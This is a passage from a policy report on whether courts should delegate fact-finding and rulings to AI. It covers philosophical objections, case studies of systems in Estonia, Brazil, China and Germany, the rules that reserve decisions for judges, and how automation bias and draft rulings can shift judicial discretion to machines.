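Chakravarti accepts AI for legal research and for finding patterns in large amounts of evidence, but would keep the verdict human, including the findings of fact it depends on. Her view still allows for clerks and for DNA tests, because jurors can question whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. Her description of AI fits a risk score better than a current language model, which can identify a source of uncertainty, such as an unchecked receipt. She also argues that a jury accepts responsibility for imposing a punishment, which doesn't depend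 on what a model can explain. This argument is strongest in criminal trials, and few people would expect a judge to feel the same weight when deciding whether the planer ran on thirty-eight nights or forty.

### Judges who could be judged

Some critics expect machines to become better than people at deciding cases but still want human judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy those who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a dangerous driver probably drives too, and could one day be the defendant. An AI system that sends people to prison can't be imprisoned itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that courts will be ready for AI judges when AI systems also stand trial as defendants.

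One reason to value this "role-reversibility" is that people may judge more carefully when they can imagine being the defendant. If so, role-reversibility is a means to better decisions, and a machine that was careful for other reasons would do as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care more about equality. Citizens who take turns judging one another govern themselves, and they would not do so if a machine judged them, even accurately.

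Roles are often reversible only in theory. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and no adult judge can be tried as a child. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only that judge and judged could exchange roles in some meaningful sense, which leaves open how remote the possibility may be. A functionalist could add that legislators who authorise an AI judge have to live under its rulings, as they do in Kieffaber's imaginary republic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably answer that this makes the citizens equal as lawmakers but still leaves them under a judge who is not one of them.

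The objection's main example is the criminal jury, and jurors mostly decide facts, so the argument covers fact-finding as well as the ruling. But it applies only to those who judge. A DNA analyser doesn't decide the case, and a clerk could be sued like anyone else. A judge may accept an AI system's count of forty nights as evidence, which the judge can reject, but not as the finding itself. On this argument, courts should let AI assist judges but should not delegate even pure questions of information to it.

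### Who answers for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas tests AI judges against the rule of law, the value that seems to offer the strongest case for them. He adopts a "thin" idea of the rule of law, a list of formal requirements that leaves out democracy and human rights. For example, laws must be clear, public and fairly stable, and officials must apply the laws that were announced. Human judges are often inconsistent. In one American study, which Tasioulas takes from Sunstein and his co-authors, one judge admitted 5 per cent of asylum applicants and another 88 per cent, although both received their cases at random.

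Tasioulas argues that even here it matters how a judge reaches a decision. People choosing a life partner have a reason to choose for themselves, even if a government data analyst would choose better. He also borrows Plato's comparison of two doctors. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the free doctor learns from the patient, explains the illness and waits for consent before treating it. A patient has reason to prefer the free doctor even if both would cure the illness equally well.

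Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, Tasioulas wants the reasons given in a judgment to be the ones that produced it. He mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. It was usually right, but no one would accept snow as a justification. Tasioulas argues that even if engineers solved this problem, an AI judge would still not be answerable for its rulings. A human judge commits to following the law and to a particular decision as the one the law supports, and can answer for that decision when the loser objects. An AI system cannot reflect on whether to make such a commitment.

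The officials who bought the system would be answerable for buying it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The officials could tell the public why they chose the system, but the joiner wants someone to answer for the choice of ten o'clock. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors, though Dhami would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas sees some wisdom in the offenders' preference, but a preference alone is weak evidence of a value, just as low ratings for AI-written rulings are weak evidence that they lack legitimacy.

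Tasioulas' description of AI is also open to dispute. He relies on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's picture of a system that pursues whatever goal its designers gave it, even making paper clips. But a language model can discuss whether a planning condition is fair and worth following. Whether it could also commit itself to following one is part of the dispute with functionalists.

Tasioulas writes about appeal judges and takes the facts as given, so his argument requires a human to make the ruling and give the reasons for it, but leaves open whether AI could find the facts. His objection does not apply to DNA tests or to a clerk's research. But a judge who signs a clerk's draft without thinking it through gives reasons that did not produce the decision, which is what Tasioulas objects to in a machine.

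Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal extends the concern to information work in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. Stern warns of "technology creep", in which courts accept a tool because it seems merely supportive and it then influences outcomes. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system, VICTOR, to help filter appeals, and the filtering affects who gets a hearing. Stern also considers assessing an offender's risk a substantive task for courts. If nobody knows what standards a tool applied, the judge can't be sure that the decision followed the law as announced.

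Stern also notes that the public accepts juries even though they give no reasons. She suggests that the problem with AI decisions may be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation. She adds that AI might compare better with human judges where politics has influenced the courts, though governments can influence AI systems too.

Tasioulas thinks process must be weighed against accuracy and cost separately for each proposal, and he does not claim to have an overall case against AI judges. He answers the complaint that real judges fall short of his ideals by saying that human judging at least makes it possible to meet them.

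### The dignity of the office

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons focus on how delegation affects judges. They are concerned with the social dignity that comes with a judge's office, which conduct or circumstances can diminish, rather than the dignity that every human being has and cannot lose. If a stranger spits near an appeal judge's feet without knowing who she is, he insults her as a person but not as a judge.

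For Tamez and Symons, this dignity depends heavily on weighing evidence and giving reasons. Judges may come to look passive if they rely on risk scores, and defensive or irrational if they reject them. They may also lose the habit of critical thinking. Advice from a machine is easy to ignore, but a respected colleague will argue back and make the judge reconsider, which Tamez and Symons call "collegial pushback".

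Proponents of the human-centred objection would reserve only the ruling and the reasoning for humans. They would let AI retrieve information and help write briefs and memos, as a clerk does, so they accept judges' use of clerks. DNA tests are harder to reconcile with their requirement that judges understand a system's outputs well enough to criticise them, because few judges could explain how a laboratory calculates the probability of a match. Courts can still rely on these tests because experts can testify about the method and its error rate, and each side can question those experts. An AI system that counts late nights could meet the same standard, but one that recommends a stopping hour could not, because such a recommendation has no error rate.

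The parties might ask why they should give anything up for the judge's dignity. Tamez and Symons answer that this dignity is part of a society's "critical social infrastructure", since people accept unwelcome rulings from courts they respect. Its value then depends partly on whether AI lowers respect for courts. Tamez and Symons also accept that it might be good for some social roles to lose dignity. Their main reply to trading dignity for fairer outcomes is that algorithmic tools do not yet offer large enough benefits. That is plausible for risk scores, which have had modest effects, but less so for language models, which beat practising lawyers at recovering missing contract terms.

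### A right to a better decision

Machinists reply that human judges can be biased, opaque and disrespectful too, so people are owed only the better decision. Cox attributes versions of the argument to Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and Cary Coglianese's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024).

Zoe McCallum made a popular case for AI judges in November 2026. According to the summary in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), she argued that an AI understands the law completely and that the time of day doesn't affect its rulings. Downes objects that people sense many things about one another that they can't name, and that AI systems are still "toys" beside the human brain. If sensing such things makes people better judges, comparing their rulings with an AI's on questions with known answers should show it. If a judge relies on a factor they can't name, the losing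 party also can't challenge it on appeal.

The machinists' reply works well against critics who say that humans see more or make fewer mistakes. It doesn't answer Tasioulas or Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think a human decision has value even when it is less accurate. To answer them, a machinist has to argue that this value is small or that better outcomes outweigh it.

Also, "better" has a clear meaning only for questions of information, such as the number of late nights, and not for choosing a stopping hour. Posner's experiments found that AI applied a legal rule without mistakes, but even he doubts that this makes it the better judge (University of Chicago Law School).

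### Judges who are unsure what they ought to do

Cox thinks both camps have overlooked "normative uncertainty", or uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even when all the facts are known. The driver of a runaway trolley may know who will die on each track and still not know whether to turn.

Humanists demand what Cox calls an aligned explanation. A judge can explain a decision by describing how he or she reached it or by giving reasons that justify it. The two explanations are aligned when the justifying reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Humanists say that machines cannot give aligned explanations. Cox replies that good human judges often don't either, even when they are honest and know their own minds.

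An invented example shows how this can happen. The workshop judge isn't sure whether the joiner's livelihood or the neighbour's sleep should come first. She thinks it 60 per cent likely that livelihood should, in which case she ought to let him work until eleven, and 40 per cent likely that sleep should, in which case she ought to stop him at ten. Stopping him at ten when livelihood comes first would be a small wrong, which she scores as 1. Letting him work until eleven when sleep comes first would be a serious wrong, which she scores as 5. The expected wrong of each order is

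ten o'clock: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

eleven o'clock: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

So she orders him to stop at ten, although she thinks the view favouring eleven is more likely to be correct. She will probably write in her judgment that sleep outweighs an hour's work, which justifies the order but isn't how she reached it.

She could publish the calculation instead. Judges rarely write like that, and a joiner who read the calculation might feel worse treated than before. But because she could publish it, Tasioulas can still claim that human judging makes a full explanation possible. Cox's argument is stronger against humanists who claim that human judges normally give such explanations.

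Cox uses the same point against the machinists. Builders usually have to give a machine an objective, and if they are unsure what it should be, they are tempted to pick the most likely one. A system built to put livelihood first would choose eleven o'clock without accounting for how bad that would be if its builders were wrong. It would also rate closing the workshop on Saturday night and on Sunday night equally if both cost the joiner the same. A judge who thought that sleep might matter would choose Sunday if the neighbour started work early on Monday.

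This criticism has less force against a language model, because a court could instruct it to consider several moral views and how much is at stake according to each. Cox notes that engineers are working on machines that can be uncertain about their objectives. But someone would still have to decide which views to include and how much weight to give each.

Cox asks how many cases one such choice should cover. Self-driving cars need general rules because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Cox suggests that courts may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. If so, a human should answer each constitutive question as it arises, rather than rely on a choice of software made years earlier. This argument gives the thesis about delegation some support that doesn't depend on dignity or on any special human ability to explain.

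### Cases that nobody hears

Keeping work for humans also does harm, and much of it falls on people waiting for a hearing. According to the blogger rawveg's *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026), India had more than 56 million pending cases in June 2026. Tasioulas cites older figures of 30 million for India and 100 million for Brazil, and an OECD finding that only 46 per cent of the world's people live under the protection of the law. The noise claim involves about eighty late nights a year, so if the neighbour waits three years for a judge and nobody makes a temporary order, she loses sleep on about 240 more nights, and a later ruling cannot undo that.

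A less accurate system can therefore leave fewer people wronged. Suppose 1,500 people bring claims each year and the judges have time for 1,000, of which they get 5 per cent, or 50, wrong. If 60 per cent of the other 500 claims are good, another 300 people do not get what they are owed, which brings the number wronged to 350. An AI system that hears all 1,500 claims and gets 8 per cent wrong makes 120 mistakes. The system does better unless a wrong ruling is more than about four times as bad as no ruling on a good claim.

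These invented figures don't account for the value of the process. But the 500 people whom no court hears have no judge who sees them or answers to them, so the human-centred values also count against long queues. Critics can reply that the state should appoint more judges, but Tasioulas observes that it is harder to persuade voters to spend money on courts than on health or security.

The number of cases a judge can decide depends on which tasks stay human. If a typical case takes five hours of fact-finding and one hour of deciding, a judge who delegates all the fact-finding can decide six times as many cases, while one who delegates only the deciding can decide a fifth more. If the judge must also spend an hour hearing the parties before ruling, as the argument from moral perception suggests, delegating the rest of the fact-finding still triples the number of cases.

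A court could instead let the parties choose between an AI finding next month and a human finding in three years. That works when both sides want a quick answer. But the joiner does not want one, because he can keep using the planer at night until there is a ruling. If the court needed his consent to use the AI, he could refuse and make the neighbour wait.

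## What courts have delegated and what the rules reserve

Estonian law allows a computer to issue a binding court order to pay a debt, without a human signature, for claims of up to €8,000. Courts in Brazil and China use more capable systems on much harder questions, but officially judges still make the rulings.

### Estonia's payment orders

The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) denies that there was ever a project, or even an ambition, to develop a robot judge for small claims. It calls the 2019 *Wired* article that started the story misleading. That article claimed that the ministry had asked for such a judge, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the claim. The ministry did plan to automate the payment order, a simple procedure for collecting debts.

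Estonia's *Code of Civil Procedure*, published in the official gazette Riigi Teataja, sets out the steps. Suppose a phone company says a customer owes it €300. The company files an electronic petition that briefly describes the debt and the evidence it could produce. It does not have to attach documents, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*. The court sends the customer a proposal to pay, which must explain that the court has not fully checked the claim. The customer has 15 days to object and need not give reasons. An objection normally moves the case to ordinary court proceedings. If the customer neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the company can enforce immediately.

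Since 2014 the code has allowed the court's information system to issue this order automatically and unsigned, provided it checks the legal conditions for doing so. In February 2022 court officials still ran the procedure, using software that generated the documents and tracked the deadlines. The volume of cases makes automation attractive. NJORD Law Firm, citing the courts' yearbook, reports that county courts received 45,566 payment-order cases in 2020, compared with 33,658 civil matters.

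In this procedure, the court only has to establish that the petition is complete, that the sum is under the limit and that no objection has arrived in time. It does not determine whether the customer really owes €300. The three checks are questions of information, and ordinary software can answer them without machine learning. The order then gives the customer a definite duty, as a judge's order does, but the system has no choice to make because the legislature has already decided what follows if the customer does not object within 15 days. The Estonian procedure is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only a human can issue a binding order, but it is little evidence on whether a machine should choose between several lawful orders.

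The procedure ran into trouble over unfair contract terms, which are harder to assess automatically. Suppose €200 of the phone company's claim is a late fee. Whether that fee is unfair is a mixed question, since it depends partly on the contract and partly on how much a company may reasonably charge. Under EU law, unfair terms do not bind consumers. *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs* (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025) explains that the EU's Court of Justice requires national courts to look for such terms on their own initiative, under certain conditions even in payment-order cases. A heavy workload does not excuse a court from this duty. But an Estonian court dealing with a payment order does not have the contract, and Kalamees and Sein (2020) had already found that creditors often used the procedure to collect on unfair terms.

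In November 2023 Estonia's Supreme Court added that lenders must prove they lent responsibly, even in this procedure. The courts later agreed to suspend its use for consumer credit claims. In ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that judges could not compare the facts with the evidence in such proceedings, and that "we're just creating more debtors". The procedure treats a borrower's silence as a sign that there is no dispute, but she may be silent because she doesn't know the loan was unlawful.

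Latvia plans something similar. In *Urgent*, a letter from the Latvian justice ministry to its Estonian counterpart, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) describes payment orders that would be made automatically rather than by a judge or any other person. The ministry asked whether Estonia's system had ever generated a wrong order and how the debtor could appeal.

### A German configurator and Brazil's drafting systems

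Kalamees and colleagues report that payment orders in Germany are mostly automated. Frankfurt's local court has also tried AI on claims that reach a judge. The court receives thousands of nearly identical claims from airline passengers. It tested Frauke, a system developed with IBM that extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, then suggests standard passages for the judgment. The judge selects the passages and signs the result.

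Flight claims suit this treatment because EU law has long fixed the compensation at €250, €400 or €600, mainly by distance. An airline does not have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay. Until 2021, people could reasonably disagree about whether a strike by the airline's own staff was extraordinary. That year, the Court of Justice ruled that a lawful strike over pay was not. Frauke can now treat that question as settled, whereas a judge would once have had to reason through it.

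Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, according to Ferrari and colleagues, and its courts have built their own systems to cope. In 2019 the Supreme Federal Court introduced VICTOR, a system trained to recognise 28 constitutional issues that recur in appeals. It flags an appeal that seems to raise one of them, or returns "inconclusive", and a civil servant reviews the result. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise the same legal question so that one ruling can settle them all. The court used Athos for 40 per cent of the recurring questions it formally recognised in 2020 and 2021.

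Matching appeals is mostly a question of information, but someone has to decide how similar two appeals must be to be grouped together. If Athos groups a widow's pension claim with 5,000 others, the court may never consider what was unusual about hers.

Brazil's newer systems write text. MARIA, launched in December 2024, drafts summaries of the Supreme Federal Court's opinions for the justices to edit. This work mostly comes after the decision, and it is an epistemic task because a summary can be accurate or inaccurate. ASSIS in Rio de Janeiro and Logos at the Superior Court of Justice write draft rulings. A draft ruling answers every question in the case, including those that only someone with authority can settle. If the workshop case went through such a system, the draft would already include a stopping hour when the judge first read it.

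### China's courts

China's systems cover a similar range of tasks, but some also put pressure on judges to agree with their results. Since 2015, courts have used a group of systems called Same Type Case Reference, which find comparable cases, suggest outcomes, calculate expected sentences and draft judgments. Ferrari and colleagues say that one purpose was to restrict judges' discretion. In Shanghai, System 206 helps authenticate evidence in criminal cases, although courts have mostly used it in simple, high-volume ones.

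Xiao Zhi 3.0, a system in Hangzhou, summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. In one widely publicised case, a court used it to hear and resolve a dispute in under thirty minutes. Some scholars say it can decide online shopping and copyright disputes itself. Ferrari and colleagues caution that it is unclear how many decisions judges make with AI assistance, or whether the parties can refuse its use.

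In November 2024 China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national language model with a database of 320 million documents and other entries. Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir, cited by Ferrari and colleagues, report that the system alerts a supervisor when a judge departs from its recommendation, and that a record of the departure counts towards the judge's performance review. The parties do not see the recommendation.

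Chinese judges formally keep the decision. A December 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court bars AI from ruling in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes, and allows courts to use its output only for reference. But if FaXin recommends eleven o'clock and a judge prefers ten, the judge risks an alert and a call from a supervisor only by choosing ten. Both hours are lawful, so the supervisor cannot be correcting an error, and the alert just pressures the judge to choose the hour FaXin recommended.

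| System | What it produces | Who officially decides | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's payment orders | An enforceable order | A court official, or the system under the statute | Epistemic, with the consequence fixed by law |
| Frauke | Case details and standard passages | A judge | Mostly epistemic |
| VICTOR | A match with a known constitutional issue | A civil servant reviews the match | Mostly epistemic |
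| MARIA | A draft summary of an opinion | The justices | Epistemic |
| ASSIS and Logos | A draft ruling | A judge | Every kind |
| Same Type Case Reference | Similar cases, a suggested outcome, a draft | A judge | Every kind |
| Xiao Zhi 3.0 | Summaries, assessments of evidence, drafts | A judge, though some scholars say the system can decide | Every kind |
| FaXin | Advice, and an alert when the judge departs from it | A judge, under supervision | Every kind |

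The legal scholar Irina Carnat argues that courts delegate public power when they use generative AI. Her claim is too broad under this report's definition of delegation, because a judge who reads the file and rewrites a draft from ASSIS has only received assistance. Her description fits FaXin better, because when judges follow its recommendation because they want to avoid a bad review, some of their power passes to whoever built and trained the system.

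### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as "high-risk", meaning they are lawful but carry extra duties. These include helping a court in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or in applying the law to the facts, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other private dispute resolution. The category excludes tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, and has exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

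The Act thus distinguishes work by whether it can affect a ruling. A system that counts the joiner's late nights would normally be high-risk, and so would one that recommends a stopping hour. Developers must declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but this duty suits only the system that counts, because a recommended stopping hour has no error rate.

A recital in the introduction to the Act adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. This one reserves only the last stage of the case for a human, so a judge who adopted an AI system's count of forty nights and then chose the hour herself would probably satisfy it.

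The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In Estonia, the Act therefore probably doesn't apply to a simple system that issues payment orders without a judge, even though it applies to a language model that reads case law for a judge who then decides everything.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for courts.

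### Rules that reserve more

Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, from March 2025, sorts AI systems into risk levels and allows courts to use AI for summaries, transcription and help with drafting. Judges may not use generative AI to determine an outcome, or even ask it what they should decide, according to Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the resolution. A human must review AI text before it goes into a decision. These rules are hard to reconcile with a system that drafts rulings, such as ASSIS, because a draft has to favour one side. To comply, a judge using ASSIS would have to choose the winner first and then request a draft for that result.

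The resolution also forbids systems that predict reoffending from someone's personality. Whether a person will reoffend is a question of information, but the thesis about delegation doesn't imply that a court should ask it. A country may decide that nobody should lose their freedom because of their temperament, even if the forecast is accurate.

The Kerala High Court in India went further in its July 2025 policy for the state's lower courts, which prohibits using AI to arrive at "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment". The ban on AI findings reserves for judges the work that the thesis would delegate. The judge in the workshop case would have to count the nights herself, even if a tested system made fewer mistakes. Given India's backlog, this lengthens the wait for people with pending cases, but it also means that a losing party always knows who found the facts.

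UNESCO officially launched its guidelines for courts, which contain 15 principles, in London on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. The UN Innovation Network's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* says they aim to strengthen "human-led justice". Rath (2025) quotes their rule that judges should not delegate any part of their mandate. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, which compares court rules, reports that Canada's guidance similarly says judges never delegate their authority to decide.

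The UNESCO and Canadian wordings are similar but may prohibit different things. Finding facts is part of a trial judge's mandate, so UNESCO's wording seems to rule out delegating the count of late nights. The Canadian wording could allow it if "authority to decide" refers only to the ruling. Neither prevents a judge from using AI for assistance.

### The right to a human judge

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people the right to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant allows no exceptions to this right. In her July 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, writes that the right "requires access to a human judge".

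The covenant doesn't say that judges must be human, since nobody drafting it in the 1950s and 1960s had to consider machine judges. A functionalist would say that a machine without a career or political friends could be more independent than a person. One reply, drawing on Satterthwaite's report, is that governments and private companies can influence how developers design and train a system, and that judges may face reprisals for departing from its advice. FaXin's performance records, as Lim and Akdemir describe them, would be an example. These reasons depend on who controls the system, so they are weaker against a system that judges control. Satterthwaite wants the judiciary to be responsible for adopting any tool that might affect its decisions.

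She also warns that AI concentrates "epistemological power", the capacity to define what counts as knowledge in a field. This complicates the idea that information work carries no authority. If one company's software found the facts in every noise dispute in a country, the company's choices about which recordings to trust would affect thousands of rulings. Each factual question would still have a correct answer, but few people outside the company might be able to show that the software's finding was wrong.

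A right of access to a human judge is narrower than a right to have a human decide everything. In Estonia, a customer can reach a judge by returning a form within 15 days, so the payment order may satisfy Satterthwaite's test even when a computer issues it. The test would then depend on whether people receive and understand the form. Kalamees and colleagues describe a related standard from the Court of Justice, under which a national procedure may breach the right to an effective remedy if it creates a significant risk that consumers will not object.

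An objection procedure of this kind would do little for the neighbour in the workshop case, because the joiner would object at once.

Many judges have been using AI without rules. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of judges and other people working in justice systems had used AI for work, while only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines.

### Where twelve British judges would draw the line

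For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen asked twelve serving judges in the United Kingdom what they would delegate to AI. They held three one-hour discussions with the judges in 2025. Five of the judges sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court.

The judges did not divide their work into information and authority, and their views on fact-finding and sentencing were close to the reverse of the thesis. They wanted trial judges to keep finding the facts, which one called "very much on the human side of the boundary". Another explained that the facts may depend on who is telling the truth. Yet some saw room for AI in sentencing, where a judge often has several lawful options. One thought human involvement in most minor sentences was "negative", because individual preferences affect the result.

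Part of the conflict is only apparent. Sentencing guidelines in England already narrow the judge's choice in minor cases, so much of the work is finding the right category. Whether a witness is honest has a correct answer, but courts seldom learn it, so nobody can easily test a machine's ability to find it. The judges were more willing to let AI set out the facts on appeal, because the trial judge has already found them and a summary can be checked against the trial judgment.

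The rest of the conflict comes from concern about the stakes. One judge contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, which a "cheap and cheerful" tool might resolve, with cases in which someone goes to prison or loses their children. Another would let AI grant extensions of time, because a mistake there can be reversed. Low stakes are a reason to tolerate errors, but they don't turn a choice into a question of information. A tool that settled the car dispute might have to decide how much of the price the seller should refund for a faulty gearbox, and several sums could be fair. The tool would still need authority to choose one, either from legislation or from the agreement of both parties.

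The judges had a practical reason for accepting that. One judge said that people in England and Wales issue about a million and a half small money claims a year, and that the vast majority never reach a judge. For those claimants, as for debtors in Estonia who don't respond to a claim, the alternative to a machine is usually an administrative procedure.

Several judges also thought that losing parties accept a result more easily after a human has listened to them, which is a reason to keep fact-finding human even if a machine becomes better at it. The discussions can't show how common these views are, because there were only twelve participants and the researchers removed the names from the quotations, so a striking remark may reflect only one person's view. Some of the distrust came from poor experiences with earlier tools, including one whose summary of a familiar case stated the opposite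 of what the court had decided. Newer systems may change those judges' minds about using AI for research more than about using it to hear witnesses.

One judge suggested a randomised trial in which half the judges would have AI assistance, to see whether fewer of their decisions were appealed. Fewer appeals might indicate better fact-finding in the lower courts, although cost also affects whether parties appeal. The trial would not help assess AI's answers to the hardest points of law. Another judge asked how anyone could show that an AI's answer was an improvement where the Supreme Court had split three to two.

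## How a reserved decision can pass to the machine

Most of these rules reserve the final decision for a human judge. The judge in the workshop case could satisfy them by signing an order to stop at ten, even if an AI system had picked the evidence she read, settled the disputed dates and proposed the hour. She would have had the power to choose another hour but might never have considered doing so. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But a decision can pass to the system in this way even if the judge checks everything.

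The public may not notice whether a judge has carefully reviewed an algorithm's recommendation or merely signed it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People see a decision by an algorithm alone as less fair than a human's, but the experiments found that having a human review the algorithm's recommendation could eliminate that gap. Participants did not see how careful the review was, so they might have given the same rating if the judge had signed without reading.

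### Choosing what the judge sees

An AI system can influence a ruling by selecting the issues and precedents that reach the judge. Trial judges in Pakistan have used an assistant called JudgeGPT, which is unrelated to the article of that name. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) explains that the assistant searches 129,235 judgments and statutes by keyword and gives the ten highest-ranked passages to a language model, which cites them in its answer. The judge can open and check each citation but gets no list of the lower-ranked passages.

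Suppose the workshop judge asks such a system about planers and noise at night. The most useful precedent concerns a bakery whose fans woke a family "in the small hours". It shares few words with her question, so it ranks fortieth and she never reads it. Every citation in the answer is genuine, so checking them would not reveal the omission. The neighbour's lawyer might know the bakery case and cite it, but a neighbour without a lawyer would lack that protection.

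Some systems also identify the issues in a case. The one in Shenzhen's courts does this, retrieves precedents and generates reasoning for the judgment, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If a list of issues for the workshop case leaves out whether a lining would quieten the wall, the judge may never consider one of her lawful options, which is to let the joiner work until eleven behind a lined wall.

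### Summaries that settle a dispute

The neighbour says the joiner ran his planer past eleven on forty nights. The joiner admits working late on ten nights but says he always stopped by half past ten, so he has admitted none of the forty. Suppose an AI summary reads "the defendant admits ten of the forty late nights". A judge who read only the summary would think that just thirty nights were in dispute. She would accept the other ten without giving reasons, because she would not know that she was deciding a disputed point.

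A judge writing in Judicature describes testing generative AI to summarise evidence and draft factual findings. If a court uses it for both, a mistake in the summary can end up in the findings without anyone going back to the file. Daily Journal's *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026) argues that judges must personally read the key evidence and pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its case).

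Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, suggest another remedy, which is to keep the whole document and have the AI highlight the important passages. Nielsen and other colleagues had earlier tested highlighting and summaries on 206 law students. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), highlighting cut task time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting can also direct attention to the wrong lines, but the joiner's full sentence about half past ten would still be on the page.

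### Discretion flattening

A reserved decision can pass to an AI even when the AI's draft ruling contains no mistakes. Karin Schwartz, a judge in California, calls this "discretion flattening" in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026). She describes an AI analysis that states the law correctly, summarises the facts accurately and recommends a reasonable outcome. A judge who reads it may fail to notice that other outcomes were also lawful. Or she may know this but start from the AI's framing of the problem, and so consider fewer alternatives than she would have alone.

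Suppose the draft for the workshop case recommends eleven o'clock and gives good reasons. The judge checks it for errors, correctly finds that eleven is within *S*, the set of permitted answers, and signs. But the law left it to her to weigh the joiner's business against the neighbour's sleep, and she has not done that. Schwartz writes that "the weighing was the judging." Ambiguity collapse does something similar to the meanings of a word.

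Schwartz considers the objection that a forceful brief or a clerk's memo can narrow a judge's thinking just as much. She replies that people tend to trust machines more, and cites 2019 experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. That reply is doubtful for judges, who have often ignored risk scores. A better reply may be that each side files a brief, while an AI draft usually has no opposing draft. A clerk's memo has no opposing memo either, but it goes to one judge, while a single AI system could write the first draft for every judge in a country.

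Suttle and Lillis found that a skilled advocate can sway an AI judge, so the draft may also favour the side with the better lawyer. The human judge may then receive that advocate's view of the case in what looks like a neutral analysis.

Any number in the draft can also influence the judge, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on sentencing in which an arbitrary number had at least as much effect as precedent. They also suspect that judges may turn to AI most often in hard cases, where judges are least sure of their own view and a model may be more likely to fail.

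### When review becomes a signature

A judge with little time may not review the draft at all. Courts had this problem before AI. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors, and only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company requests a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because nobody has contested the claim. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

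Worledge and colleagues randomly sampled 92 requests and found that the court had granted all of them. Six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as an expired time limit or no proof that the company owned the debt. The staff were checking paperwork from creditors. If a court gave them AI drafts instead and still allowed four minutes a case, there is little reason to expect a closer review.

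AI can also increase the number of cases each judge has to decide. Zheng (2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen, using the city's AI system, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. For a judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year, the time available for each case fell from about four hours to two hours and forty minutes. If the system saved that much searching and typing, the judges had as long to think as before, but the caseload figures don't measure the time saved.

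### What reviewers catch

In the most encouraging experiment on legal work, part of the same Los Angeles study, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review debt cases and gave each student twelve files, with up to ten minutes for each. A randomly chosen group also received AI recommendations, each supported by quotations from the file. Averaged across the requirements, this group's accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and its members worked about a quarter faster. They rejected cases with defects serious enough to prevent judgment in 82 per cent of reviews, compared with 73 per cent for the unaided students, but each group had only 11 such reviews.

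The assisted students caught most of the system's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The requirements were questions of information, such as the date of the last payment, and a student could check an answer by reading the quoted line. This was quicker than finding the answer from scratch, but a recommended stopping hour has no quoted line to check it against.

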